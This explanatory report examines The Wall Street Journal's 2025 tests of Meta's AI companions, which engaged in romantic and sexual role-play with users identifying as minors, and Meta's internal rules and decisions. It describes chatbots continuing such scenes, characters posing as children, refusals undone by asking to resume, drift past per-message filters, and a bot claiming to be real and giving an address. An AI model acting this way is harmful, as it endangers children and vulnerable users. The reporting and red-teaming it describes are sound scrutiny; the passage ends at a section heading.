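# The Wall Street Journal's 2025 investigation of sexual role-play with minors by Meta's AI companions

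## What were Meta's AI companions, and why did they have celebrity voices?

Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, began adding chatbots to its apps in September 2023. People used them to look things up and plan trips, but also as friends, confidants and romantic partners. A chatbot used in this social way is called an AI companion. On 26 April 2025, The Wall Street Journal published Jeff Horwitz's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users—Even Children* (2025), which reported the results of several months of testing. Meta's chatbots had taken part in sexual role-play with test users who said they were minors. In some cases the chatbots did so in the voices of famous actors whom Meta had paid. Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative, but changed its products both before and after the article appeared.

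### The assistant and the characters

The Journal tested two products. One is Meta AI, the company's general assistant and a rival to ChatGPT. At the time, users could open it from the search bar in Meta's apps or from a blue and pink circle in the corner of the screen, and ask it for a fact, a picture or a holiday plan. At its Connect conference in September 2024, a year after the assistant's first release, Meta (2024) said more than 400 million people used it each month and 185 million each week. CNN (2024) said it was unclear how Meta measured use, and in 2025 The Wall Street Journal described chatbots as not yet hugely popular among Meta's three billion users.

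An AI character is a chatbot with a set personality. Meta wrote the first 28 itself and released them alongside Meta AI in 2023. In July 2024 it began to open AI Studio, a tool that let anyone in the United States build a character (Meta, 2024). Users chose a name, personality, tone, picture and tagline, starting from a template or from scratch. They could keep the character private, share it with friends, or release it publicly on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. Meta's launch post gave tame examples, including a guide to local dining customs, an adviser on camera lenses and a dog that offered encouragement. Meta banned characters based on religious figures or on real people who had not consented, and said it reviewed characters before release. NBC News nonetheless found numerous characters that broke those bans, according to ARPU's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots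 Depicting Hitler, Jesus*. Since 10 August 2026 users can no longer create or edit characters, though Meta has kept the existing ones running.

Meta's product staff hoped that people would use the AI companions to plan travel, talk about sports and get help with history homework. People familiar with the work told the Journal that companionship, often with romantic overtones, became the main use instead. The Journal reported that Meta was the only leading AI company to let its chatbots offer the full range of social contact, including selfies, live voice conversation and romantic role-play, in which the bot acts as the user's partner.

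At the start of 2025, anyone aged 13 or over could use Meta AI. Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, points out that Meta had no strong check on users' ages, so it relied largely on the birth dates they entered.

It is less clear when Meta barred teenagers from AI characters. The Journal, citing employees and documents from the time, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved barring teen accounts (ages 13 to 17) from them in late 2024. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reported that accounts with under-18 birth dates got an error page instead of AI Studio in tests on 29 April 2025, three days after the Journal's article. Meta may have enforced the bar months after approving it, or in stages, but neither outlet said when it took effect.

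### One model, many personas

Both products run on a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and produces a likely continuation. Meta's models are called Llama, and the company can use the same one for many characters.

Meta first trains the model on an enormous amount of text, including public Facebook and Instagram posts, until it can continue a recipe, a quarrel or a love letter in the right style. A second round of training, known as fine-tuning, teaches the model to answer questions and hold a conversation. The character is added last, as written text. According to Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), the tool generates a draft from the builder's first idea, and the builder works from that draft to supply a description, instructions and some example responses. Each time the user writes, the software gives the model the character's description, the conversation so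 far and the new message as one long text, and the model produces the next reply. If the description of a grandmother who loves poodles (the Journal's example) is replaced with that of a football coach, the same model replies in the coach's manner.

A licensed voice is a synthetic version of a celebrity's voice that Meta paid to use. In principle, it affects only how Meta AI's replies sound, not which character the assistant plays. In some of the Journal's tests, however, the assistant also played the actor whose voice it was using.

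A model that can continue almost any text will also produce text that Meta does not want in its apps. *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, a booklet Meta published in September 2023, describes the limits on the model, called guardrails. They start with written content rules, which define what counts as a violation. People mark sample replies as safe or unsafe under those rules. Meta uses their marks to train a reward model, a second program that scores replies, and then adjusts the chatbot to produce more high-scoring replies. A separate reward model scores helpfulness, since a reply that does exactly what the user asked may break the rules. Meta also gives the model a cautionary instruction before it answers, and trains it further on the careful answers that result.

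Testers then red-team the system, deliberately trying to make it misbehave to find its weak points. Meta reported thousands of hours of red-teaming, in categories that included sexually explicit content, and used the failures in further training. During a conversation, filters scan the user's message and the model's reply. If either looks like a violation, the user receives a stock safety message instead of the reply.

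The people who rate replies work from the written rules, and the filters are based on them too, so whatever the rules permit will tend to pass every later stage. The Journal reported that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Such an exemption would have loosened both the training and the filters.

Even under strict rules, guardrails are more likely to fail in a long role-play, though this is an inference from the design rather than a research finding. The model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. After forty exchanges of flirtation, most of that text is flirtation, and the most likely continuation is more of it. The safety instruction at the top and a single statement of the user's age near the beginning make up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows.

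Fiction makes this harder because Meta trains the model to be helpful, and being helpful in a role-play means staying in character. When a user states their real age during a story, the model can also treat it as a detail of the plot. A scene can drift from a walk on the beach to a sexual encounter in steps that each look harmless, so a filter that checks each message separately will miss the change. A refusal does not erase the earlier conversation, and the Journal's testers could often get past one by asking the chatbot to go back to the earlier scene. Meta conceded in the 2023 booklet that the tension between safety and helpfulness would sometimes lead its chatbots to produce inappropriate material.

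### The voice deals

On 2 August 2024, Lucas Shaw (2024) reported for Bloomberg, in *Meta bids millions for celebrity voices in AI race*, that Meta was offering Hollywood celebrities millions of dollars for the right to record and use their voices. The company was in talks with the English actor Judi Dench and the American comic actors Awkwafina and Keegan-Michael Key. Unnamed sources told Shaw that Meta had discussed a chatbot that might serve as a digital assistant, like Apple's Siri, or as a friend.

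The negotiations had stopped and started many times over how the voices could be used. Meta wanted the right to use each voice in many ways on a single project for a fixed term, while the actors' representatives wanted stricter limits. Hollywood's writers and actors had gone on strike the year before, partly to win protection against AI, but by the time of Shaw's report the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had agreed on terms with Meta.

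Meta announced at Connect on 25 September 2024 that users of Facebook, Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram could now talk aloud to Meta AI and hear it answer. It said five celebrity voices would follow soon: those of Awkwafina, Dench, Key, the wrestler-turned-actor John Cena, and Kristen Bell, who voiced Princess Anna in Disney's *Frozen*. The voice features worked only in English, and only in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Users could also choose an ordinary computer-generated voice.

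Competition was the obvious motive. CNN described the new feature as part of Meta's effort to keep up with ChatGPT, whose maker, OpenAI, was rolling out an advanced voice mode. Earlier that year, OpenAI had got into trouble for demonstrating a voice that sounded very like Scarlett Johansson, who had declined to take part. OpenAI denied basing the voice on her but paused its use. By paying its actors, Meta could use recognisable voices without a similar dispute, and a familiar voice could also get people to try an assistant they might otherwise ignore.

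The Journal is the main source for what Meta paid and promised. It reported that Meta made deals worth up to seven figures with celebrities including Bell, Dench and Cena, and assured them it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit discussions. The Journal attributed the assurance to unnamed people familiar with the matter and quoted no contract, so it is uncertain how firmly Meta bound itself. A promise of this kind is plausible, though, because the actors' side had pushed hard for limits in the talks that Shaw described.

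Press accounts sometimes confuse these voices with text-only characters that Meta launched in late 2023, which used the likenesses of celebrities such as Kendall Jenner, Snoop Dogg and Tom Brady. The one based on the footballer Sam Kerr was called Sally, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. Meta spent millions on the likenesses, but the characters were unpopular, and the company removed them in less than a year, before it introduced the licensed voices. 404 Media's summary of the Journal's findings mistakenly counted the celebrity bots among the AI Studio characters. According to the Journal, Meta AI spoke in Cena's voice. The difference matters for responsibility because Meta itself, rather than an outside user, had created the assistant's personality and bought the voice.

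### What Meta told parents and Congress

In September 2023, a year before Meta introduced the celebrity voices, the Journal reported that the company was planning dozens of chatbots to attract a younger audience. Senator Edward Markey (2023), a Massachusetts Democrat, then wrote to Zuckerberg, urging Meta to pause the release of any AI chatbots until it understood how they would affect young users. He worried chiefly about data collection, advertising that children might not recognise and the pull of a chatbot that seems like a real person. He also asked whether Meta had researched the social and emotional effects on young people, but he did not raise sexual content.

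Meta (2023) replied in October and did not offer a pause. Kevin Martin, its vice-president for North American policy, wrote that only people aged 13 and up could use the features and that the company routinely tested its models to keep them suitable for that whole age range. Parents who supervised a teenager's Messenger account would get a notice the first time the teenager chatted with an AI. Asked about research, Martin listed safeguards and advisory councils but cited no study. Markey (2025) later described his original letter as a request to keep minors off the chatbots, but he had asked for a pause on all releases, which would have applied to adults too.

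Meta published *Parent's guide to generative AI*, by the online-safety nonprofit ConnectSafely. The version the Journal quoted described the tools as "available to everyone" and mentioned guidelines on what a model could and could not produce. It did not mention companionship or romantic role-play, and ConnectSafely did not add either subject when it revised the guide on 29 April 2025, three days after the Journal's article. The guide's advice dealt with false information, scams, privacy and honesty in schoolwork.

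According to the Journal, Meta had told parents the bots were safe and appropriate for all ages, but the words it quoted from the guide don't go quite that far. Meta's *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023) comes closer. Meta wrote there that training on safety guidelines made its models less likely to give replies "inappropriate for all ages on our apps", but did not guarantee that they never would. Still, a parent who read both documents would have had no reason to suspect that the assistant open to a 13-year-old could also play a romantic partner.

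In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg made a case for AI friends. He said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants something like 15, and that AI could meet some of that demand, probably without replacing in-person friendships. He was wary of ruling out uses in advance because, in his experience, when people find something valuable and a designer thinks it is bad for them, the people are usually right. He was speaking about users in general and did not address teenagers separately in that answer.

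## What did the Journal's tests find, and was Meta's objection to them sound?

The Journal began its tests in January 2025, according to an editors' note in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI. The newspaper's reporters had learned that people inside Meta were worried about how the chatbots treated minors. Over the next several months, they held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI, including in its licensed voices, and with AI characters that users had built.

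The reporters set up accounts for users of different ages, as Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Chatbots Can Have Sexual Conversations with Underage Users* explained. The testers' assumed ages went beyond the range of 13 to 17 given in EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*. In one conversation the user was supposedly 12. In others the user was an adult, because the Journal also wanted to know what an adult could do with a character that claimed to be a child.

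Every account has a birth date, so Meta can apply stricter rules to a teen account before a conversation starts. Users can also state their age in the chat, where the model reads it as part of the text. The Journal tested both methods. *Meta AI*, from the German technology site heise online, notes that sexual conversations took place even on a young person's account, where stricter safeguards should have applied.

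Press reports often fail to distinguish between accounts labelled as minors' and users who identified as minors. Engadget's *Meta’s AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations* describes one of the best-known tests as involving an account labelled as a 14-year-old's, while other reports describe a user who identified as 14. The second description is a weaker claim and probably the safer one.

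The Journal reported examples and rough proportions, not a failure rate. Many organisations later repeated its findings, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. The South Carolina Attorney General (2025) sent Meta a letter on behalf of 28 states that listed the findings and cited the Journal's article for each one. The children's advocacy group Fairplay (2025) relied on the same article in a letter from more than 80 organisations. These letters show how seriously people took the tests, but they do not independently confirm the results.

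### What the chatbots did

Meta AI took part in a sexual role-play with a test account registered to a 13-year-old boy. According to Fairplay, the chatbot referred to the boy's age during the scene and mentioned the need to hide it from his parents. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kathy Castor, six members of the House of Representatives wrote that some chatbots continued sexual role-play while acknowledging that the user was underage.

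This is the hardest of the Journal's findings for Meta to explain away, because the assistant was Meta's own product and the birth date was on the account. The assistant's replies also included the user's age, so the failure can't be explained by the model losing track of an age mentioned early in a long chat.

In another test, Meta AI was using John Cena's voice and the user claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. The assistant asked the user to confirm that she was ready. After the tester did so, it moved on to a scenario that the Journal called graphic and did not print. The question did not work as a safeguard, because the assistant treated a child's agreement as permission.

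In another scene, a tester asked the bot with Cena's voice what would happen if a police officer walked in after a sexual encounter with a 17-year-old fan. The bot described the officer arresting Cena for statutory rape, and Cena then losing his wrestling contract, titles, sponsors and reputation.

The attorneys general wrote that the tool had "demonstrated its awareness" that the behaviour was wrong and illegal. The evidence doesn't establish awareness, because a model trained on text that includes many celebrity scandals can continue such a story without being aware of anything. But the reply does show that the model could name the crime when a user asked about it, so missing information about the law can't explain why the assistant played the scene. Meta could therefore have tried setting a second copy of the model to check conversations for illegal conduct, which might well have caught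 this one.

Using Kristen Bell's voice, Meta AI played Princess Anna from *Frozen* and talked about love to a user it described as a 12-year-old boy. The lines reprinted in Information Age's *Meta's celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minors* are romantic rather than sexual, so this case is milder than the Cena conversations. It is still a clear failure, because Meta did not allow 12-year-olds to use the assistant and the age alone was a reason to stop. Meta had also paid for Bell's voice but not for Disney's character, and Disney objected.

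Several outlets listed Judi Dench's voice among those that would engage in sexual chats, but the examples they repeated came from Cena's and Bell's.

The AI characters raised a different problem. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that the vast majority of the user-built characters the Journal reviewed would take part in sexual scenarios with adults. If the characters had all been adults, that would have been a question of taste and policy. Some of them, however, presented themselves as children:

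- A character with the persona of a 12-year-old boy promised not to tell his parents about dating an adult man.
- A character that identified itself as a girl in eighth grade, where pupils are usually 13 or 14, steered conversations towards sex. It took part in sexual role-play with a tester who posed as a middle-school principal.
- A character that claimed to be a high-school junior in Oakland, California, suggested that a reporter in the city meet it at a real café nearby. On learning that he was a 43-year-old man, it made up a romantic scene in which it sneaked him into its bedroom.

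The attorneys general said Meta had approved such characters and recommended them as popular. No child took part in these conversations. The attorneys general feared that adults could use the characters to practise grooming. That worry is reasonable, but the Journal's tests could not measure how such role-play affects the people who engage in it.

### What Meta changed, and what the retests found

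The Journal showed Meta its findings before publishing them, and Meta changed its products. Accounts registered to minors could no longer use Meta AI for sexual role-play. Meta also sharply restricted explicit audio in the celebrity voices.

Reports differ on how far Meta's first change went. Heise online wrote that minors' accounts could no longer have romantic conversations with Meta AI, and eWeek reported that Meta had limited romantic role-play to adults. TechSpot, in a more detailed report, described a version of the assistant that would not go beyond kissing with teen accounts. If TechSpot is right, Meta had stopped sexual scenes for teenagers but still let the assistant play their romantic partner.

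The Journal then tested Meta AI again and found that it still often went along with romantic fantasies when users said they were underage. In one conversation the assistant played a track coach who was romantically involved with a middle-school student, and told the student that they had to be careful.

The assistant sometimes refused, or tried to move the user on to something innocent, such as building a snowman. But the American Parents Coalition (2025), in a letter asking Congress to investigate, quoted the Journal's finding that these barriers could "regularly be overcome" by simply asking the chatbot to resume. A teenager could do that without any technical skill.

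Meta's new block depended on the birth date on the account, while TechSpot describes the retests as conversations with users who said they were underage. It is unclear which of them had teen accounts. The retests therefore do not prove that the block failed on the accounts it covered, but they suggest that a 13-year-old who had signed up with an adult's birth date could tell Meta AI their real age and still get it to play a romantic partner. This was a large gap because Meta had no strong check on birth dates.

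Meta did less about the characters. Adult accounts could still have romantic role-play with characters that described themselves as high-school-aged. The Journal had given Meta evidence about the eighth-grade character, including that it encouraged fantasies about an authority figure dominating a child, but the character was still available two months later. Meta could have removed it the same day, even if it objected to the Journal's methods.

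### Was the testing "manufactured"?

Meta told the Journal that the testing was "manipulative and unrepresentative of how most users engage with AI companions." A spokesperson called the use the Journal described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and said the new measures would hinder anyone else who wanted to "spend hours manipulating our products into extreme use cases". Meta also denied that it had neglected safeguards. Nusca (2025) pointed out in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report*, written for Fortune, that the company did not deny what the chatbots had done.

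Meta was almost certainly right that the tests were unrepresentative. The reporters were looking for failures and chose ages and scenarios likely to produce them, so their hundreds of conversations don't show how teenagers usually use Meta AI.

But the tests resembled red-teaming, which looks for weaknesses in a system, so they did not need to be representative. The Journal could show that Meta AI would role-play sexually with a user it had reason to think was 13 and that its refusals gave way easily, but not how often this happened to real children. Meta's objection applies only to claims about frequency, which the tests could not support anyway, so it does not undermine what the Journal found about the chatbot's safeguards.

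Meta red-teamed its own models and later used a method similar to the Journal's on its competitors. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) described how Meta contractors reportedly used fake teen accounts to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. They sent more than 45,000 prompts in a single round in August 2025, many written as if by children in crisis, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI*, which drew on reporting by WIRED. Meta defended this as responsible, industry-standard safety testing. If inventing teenagers is a sound way to test rivals' chatbots, it is hard to see why it would be manipulative to test Meta's the same way.

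Meta's claim about hours of manipulation would matter more if each failure had taken hours, because a chatbot that fails only after an afternoon of expert effort is much safer than one that fails at the second request. The Journal spent many hours on the project as a whole, but by its account a single request was often enough to get past a refusal. Meta staff had described the same weakness in an internal note. The Journal also found that some chatbots would sometimes escalate a conversation themselves.

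The word "hypothetical" is the least convincing part of Meta's objection. People reportedly used Meta's AI companions mainly for companionship, which was often romantic. Gizmodo suspected that some people were also trying to have sexual conversations with them, given the booming market for sexual chatbots. Neither point shows how many of the users were minors, but teenagers could open the assistant in apps they already used, and it would be surprising if none of them had tried what adults were doing.

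Five months after the article, Torney (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI chatbots, including Meta AI, were "not a theoretical problem", because children were already using them on a massive scale. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for parents, judged Meta AI unsuitable for anyone under 18. Its main objection was that the assistant helped teenagers plan dangerous activities while dismissing real requests for support. This objection is evidence of weak safeguards in general, but not of how often sexual role-play occurred.

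### What the 0.02% figure measures

Meta offered one figure, which Gülen (2025) reports most precisely in *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users*. Over a 30-day period, sexual content accounted for 0.02% of the responses that Meta AI and AI Studio gave to users under 18. EMARKETER credits the figure to the technology news site TechCrunch, which appears to have reported it first. Neither account cites a Meta document that explains the measurement, so the figure is best treated as a company statement.

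If the figure is accurate, 1 response in 5,000 was sexual. At that rate, 10 million responses would include 2,000 sexual ones, but the real total is unknown. Meta put the assistant's audience at 700 million people a month, according to heise online, but that number covers all ages.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with the word "hypothetical". Meta's own count means its chatbots were sending sexual content to real minors, unless all of those responses were harmless, such as answers to health questions.

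Meta's figure doesn't show how many teenagers received sexual responses. Suppose the 10 million responses went to 200,000 teenagers, 50 each. If the 2,000 sexual responses all went to different teenagers, 1% of the group received one. If they went to teenagers who received only sexual responses that month, just 40 teenagers, or 0.02%, were affected, but each received 50. Meta's figure is consistent with both cases, and a parent or regulator would want to know which was closer to the truth.

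The figure also mixes romantic conversations with everything else that teenagers asked. The overall share is the product of two others:

share of all responses that are sexual = share that come in romantic chats × share of those that are sexual

If 1 response in 1,000 came in a romantic chat, and sexual responses came up only in those chats, an overall share of 0.02% would mean that 20% of the responses in romantic chats were sexual. Counting a month of homework questions can make the overall share tiny without making the romantic chats any safer. The Journal tested what happened once a romantic chat had begun, so its findings and Meta's figure can both be right.

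It is also unclear what Meta counted and which 30 days it chose. If its software looked only for responses that broke the rules, it could have missed those that the reported exemption for romantic role-play allowed. If the 30 days came after the changes, the count would be weak evidence about the product that the Journal began testing in January.

The figure does not cover some of the Journal's findings. A 13-year-old who gave an adult's birth date would probably not count as a user under 18, unless Meta had worked out their real age some other way. Adults who role-played with child characters would not count either, so the figure could be zero even if that role-play continued.

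Meta could have made a much stronger case by publishing the number of teen accounts that received at least one sexual response, the total number that used the chatbots, and its definition of sexual content. Outsiders could then have judged whether the failures the Journal found were rare or common.

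## What had Meta's staff warned, and who decided?

To explain why Meta's chatbots behaved as they did in tests with users who claimed to be children, The Wall Street Journal relied mostly on unnamed people who had worked on the products. They said that Zuckerberg had pushed for looser guardrails and that safety staff had warned of the same failures the reporters later found. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

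Two sets of internal documents have since come out. The rulebook for the chatbots became public in August 2025, and a batch of staff emails and messages followed in January 2026. Jeff Horwitz, who had moved from the Journal to Reuters, reported on both. The same people may have talked to him for all three stories, so the stories' agreement counts for less than it would if they came from three newsrooms. The documents are stronger evidence because Meta confirmed that the rulebook was genuine, and New Mexico's attorney general obtained the messages from Meta through a lawsuit.

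Horwitz and his Reuters colleague Engen Tham won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for Beat Reporting. The award was for six Reuters articles from 2025, two about the chatbots and four about scam advertising. It did not cover the Journal's investigation or the January 2026 report.

### The Defcon contest and the exemption

Small companies were already selling AI companions that would produce sexual text and pictures on request, but Meta at first set strict limits on racy conversation because it had advertisers to please and users of all ages.

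In 2023 Defcon, a major hacker conference, hosted a competition to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's chatbot was far less likely than its rivals to give sexual or other unplanned responses, but it was also more boring. According to the Journal, product managers told staff afterwards that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious.

Meta then loosened the limits, including by exempting romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. The Journal wrote that Zuckerberg had pushed Meta towards looser guardrails, but it did not report that he had asked for this exemption. Judging by its sources' accounts, he complained that Meta was too cautious, and others worked out which limits to relax.

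The Journal's sources said Zuckerberg gave managers a similar rebuke in the autumn of 2024 for being slow to make the chatbots more humanlike. He wanted to know why the bots couldn't use a person's profile data in conversation, send the first message or join a video call, and why they needed such strict guardrails. He said he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and "won't miss on this", according to employees familiar with his remarks.

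### What safety staff asked for

Staff warned that the exemption would give adults access to sexualised characters posing as minors, and give minors access to chatbots that would take part in sexual fantasies. The Journal's testers later found both. If the sources are right, Meta can't claim the problem was unforeseen.

Ending romantic conversation was out of the question because of Zuckerberg's wishes, so safety staff lobbied for two narrower changes. They wanted to stop characters from impersonating minors and to keep underage users away from any chatbot capable of sexual role-play. Under both changes, adults could have kept their romantic chatbots.

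According to the same sources, Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to open companionship chatbots only to older teenagers. Staff kept lobbying and brought in more senior executives. In late 2024 he approved barring teen accounts from using AI characters. That approval is better supported than the veto because the Journal had documents from the time.

The ban did not cover Meta AI or adults who talked to characters posing as children. The Journal reported that safety staff were frustrated that generative AI product leaders were comfortable with the balance they had struck between usage and propriety.

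In an internal note, one Meta employee described multiple red-teaming examples in which the AI broke its rules "within a few prompts", even after the tester said they were 13. Another wrote that the mental health effects of close bonds with chatbots were still largely unknown, and that Meta should not be testing them on young people. The Journal quoted both employees but did not name them or date what they wrote.

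Testimony in New Mexico's lawsuit later supported the employee's complaint about weak guardrails. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* describes the work of Damon McCoy, a professor there who served as an expert witness. He cited internal Meta tests in which the chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time. That was the worst result, and the university's notice doesn't give the date, product or category of the test. Like the Journal's tests, the figure can't show how often real teenagers received such replies.

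### The rulebook

The red-teaming note described a chatbot breaking Meta's rules. On 14 August 2025, less than four months after the Journal's article, Reuters showed that the rules were also part of the problem.

Reuters's two articles that day drew on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which replies to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Reuters did not list Zuckerberg among the approvers.

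The standards allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. They included sample lines of acceptable romantic role-play with a minor, and they let a chatbot praise a child's physical attractiveness. One example involved an eight-year-old, five years below Meta's minimum age. The standards did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters quoted no similar limit for teenagers, though the document was long and may have contained one.

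Meta had told its own trainers, in written standards, that romantic role-play with minors was acceptable. This is the strongest confirmation of anything in the Journal's account, and it does not depend on an unnamed source. Under the standards, an acceptable reply was not necessarily an ideal one, but a contractor who followed them would still have approved such role-play.

The exemption for explicit content that the Journal reported is less certain, because Reuters did not quote a matching clause. The sample lines Reuters printed were suggestive, but none described a sex act, so the graphic scenes in the Journal's tests went further than anything the published passages permitted.

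The rulebook is still consistent with the red-teaming note. Meta's rules let the assistant play a 13-year-old's romantic partner, so its guardrails had to stop the scene before it became sexual. A ban on all romance with minors would have been much easier to enforce, because the chatbot could have refused the role-play from the start.

The rulebook also did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. That may help explain why one character in the Journal's tests suggested a real café near the reporter.

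The second Reuters article showed that the gap could also endanger adults. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had suffered a stroke, exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character Meta itself had made. The chatbot told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet it, and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

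### Were the passages a mistake?

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them. He said Meta's policies prohibited both content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta kept the provisions that allowed romantic role-play with adults and declined to give Reuters the revised document.

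Meta had given a slightly different explanation in August, when a representative said the offending passages were hypotheticals rather than actual policy, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. That is a weak defence, because the examples in any rulebook are hypothetical and people learn from them how to apply the rules. A contractor who found a sample line marked acceptable would have taken it as an instruction.

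The claim of error deserves more consideration. People who approve 200 pages may not read every example, and a department's approval doesn't prove that its head agreed with each line. But a mistake doesn't usually come with several worked examples. Meta may also have had a stricter policy in another document, but then the people who trained the chatbots had two contradictory sets of rules.

The timing also reflects badly on Meta. It removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them in August. By then it had known of the Journal's findings for months and had already changed how Meta AI treated teen accounts. Anyone checking why the assistant would flirt with a 13-year-old should have started with the written rules on how it could talk to children.

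Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots' design and training told Reuters that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on getting people to use the chatbots more. Two of them described meetings in 2024 at which Zuckerberg scolded product managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this. Their accounts resemble what the Journal had reported about the autumn of 2024, but Reuters and the Journal may have had the same sources, and the accounts concern a later period than Defcon.

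### The New Mexico documents

The messages published in 2026 came from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed against Meta in December 2023. The suit was originally about harm to children on Meta's social media platforms. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that, at a hearing on 7 November 2025, Torrez won a dispute over including chatbot records. Meta had objected that producing them was "entirely infeasible" so close to the trial.

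Torrez's office filed a selection of the records, which became public on 26 January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described them the next day. The state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. The state is suing Meta, and the messages are more mixed than its allegation suggests.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create and market a product that made "U18 romantic AI's for adults", using Meta's shorthand for under 18. Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block adults from creating such characters because "it sexualizes minors."

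Two senior people at Meta objected in writing to underage characters about six months before the company began to open AI Studio to the public. The Journal's claim that staff had warned about such characters therefore no longer depends on anonymous sources.

In an email that Reuters did not date, Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, called the company's approach to sexualised AI companions unwise. He feared that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of them. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked, and he predicted a backlash. Meta later described the Journal's tests as "hypothetical", which is hard to reconcile with Clegg's warning.

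### What did Zuckerberg want?

The filing cites no message or memo that Zuckerberg wrote. Other people reported his views, and some of those reports help him.

In a February 2024 message, an employee whose name the filing redacts described two of Zuckerberg's positions. He thought Meta should block AI companions from explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and he agreed with Sinha and Davis that adults should not be able to have romantic interactions with under-18 characters. Stone cited these positions as proof that even the documents the state chose did not support its case.

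According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, however, he wanted Meta to present its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship", to be "less restrictive than proposed", and to let adults have racier conversations about sex. These positions are compatible with the ones in the message, since a chief executive can reasonably want firm limits for 14-year-olds and loose ones for adults. But "less restrictive than proposed" means that someone had proposed tighter limits and he had rejected at least some of them. If the summary is accurate, Meta's denial that he resisted safeguards was too broad.

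Zuckerberg's sworn testimony in the same case points to a similar outlook in his decision to lift a temporary ban on Instagram filters that imitated plastic surgery. Fortune (2026) reported that he said he cared about "not cracking down on the ways that people can express themselves" and had not found the anecdotal examples of harm convincing. This can't prove what he decided about chatbots, but it makes the meeting summary easier to believe.

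The evidence that Zuckerberg decided against parental controls is secondhand and weaker than the headlines suggested. In March 2024 one employee told another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that generative AI leaders had resisted, "stating Mark decision". Those leaders may have reported Zuckerberg's position correctly, or they may have used his name to end an argument. The same exchange mentioned work on romance chatbots that would be open to users under 18.

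Meta told Engadget that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, and that it had announced further controls in October 2025. It had just paused teenagers' access to AI characters until those controls were ready. Seeing that a child uses a chatbot does not let a parent switch it off, and Meta's statement did not address whether Zuckerberg had rejected an off switch in 2024.

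Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". The complaint is partly fair, because Torrez's lawyers chose the messages to win a case and had no reason to include any in which Zuckerberg demanded more protection. Meta could answer the charge by publishing the surrounding messages, or Zuckerberg's own instructions if he wrote any down.

The trial ended in a verdict against Meta, but the court made no finding about who had set the chatbots' rules. Only one of the 79 findings of fact in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) concerns chatbots. It rests on testimony by Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised interactions.

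Several of the Journal's claims about Zuckerberg therefore still rest on unnamed sources. No published document mentions his reaction to Defcon or links him to the exemption for romantic role-play. The reported veto is also unconfirmed, and the February message casts some doubt on it. Still, he could have opposed explicit chats with younger teenagers while refusing to bar them from companionship chatbots. A 13-year-old could then still have used a companion, with only guardrails to keep the chats from becoming sexual.

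It is unclear why adults could still have romantic role-play with high-school-aged characters in April 2025, more than a year after Zuckerberg had reportedly said they should not. The employee may have misreported him, he may have changed his mind, or Meta may have failed to carry out his wishes. In the last case, he would not have wanted such characters but would still be responsible for them. By the Journal's account, he did press his managers when they were slow to make the chatbots more humanlike.

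## What did lawmakers and advocates demand, and what changed?

Disney, one of the first to demand a change, told the Journal that it had never authorised Meta to use its characters in sexual role-play and had demanded that Meta stop immediately. Disney could threaten to sue over Princess Anna because it owns the character, but it had no claim over the track coach or the eighth-grade girl, so pressure over those characters had to come from lawmakers and advocacy groups.

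### The first letters

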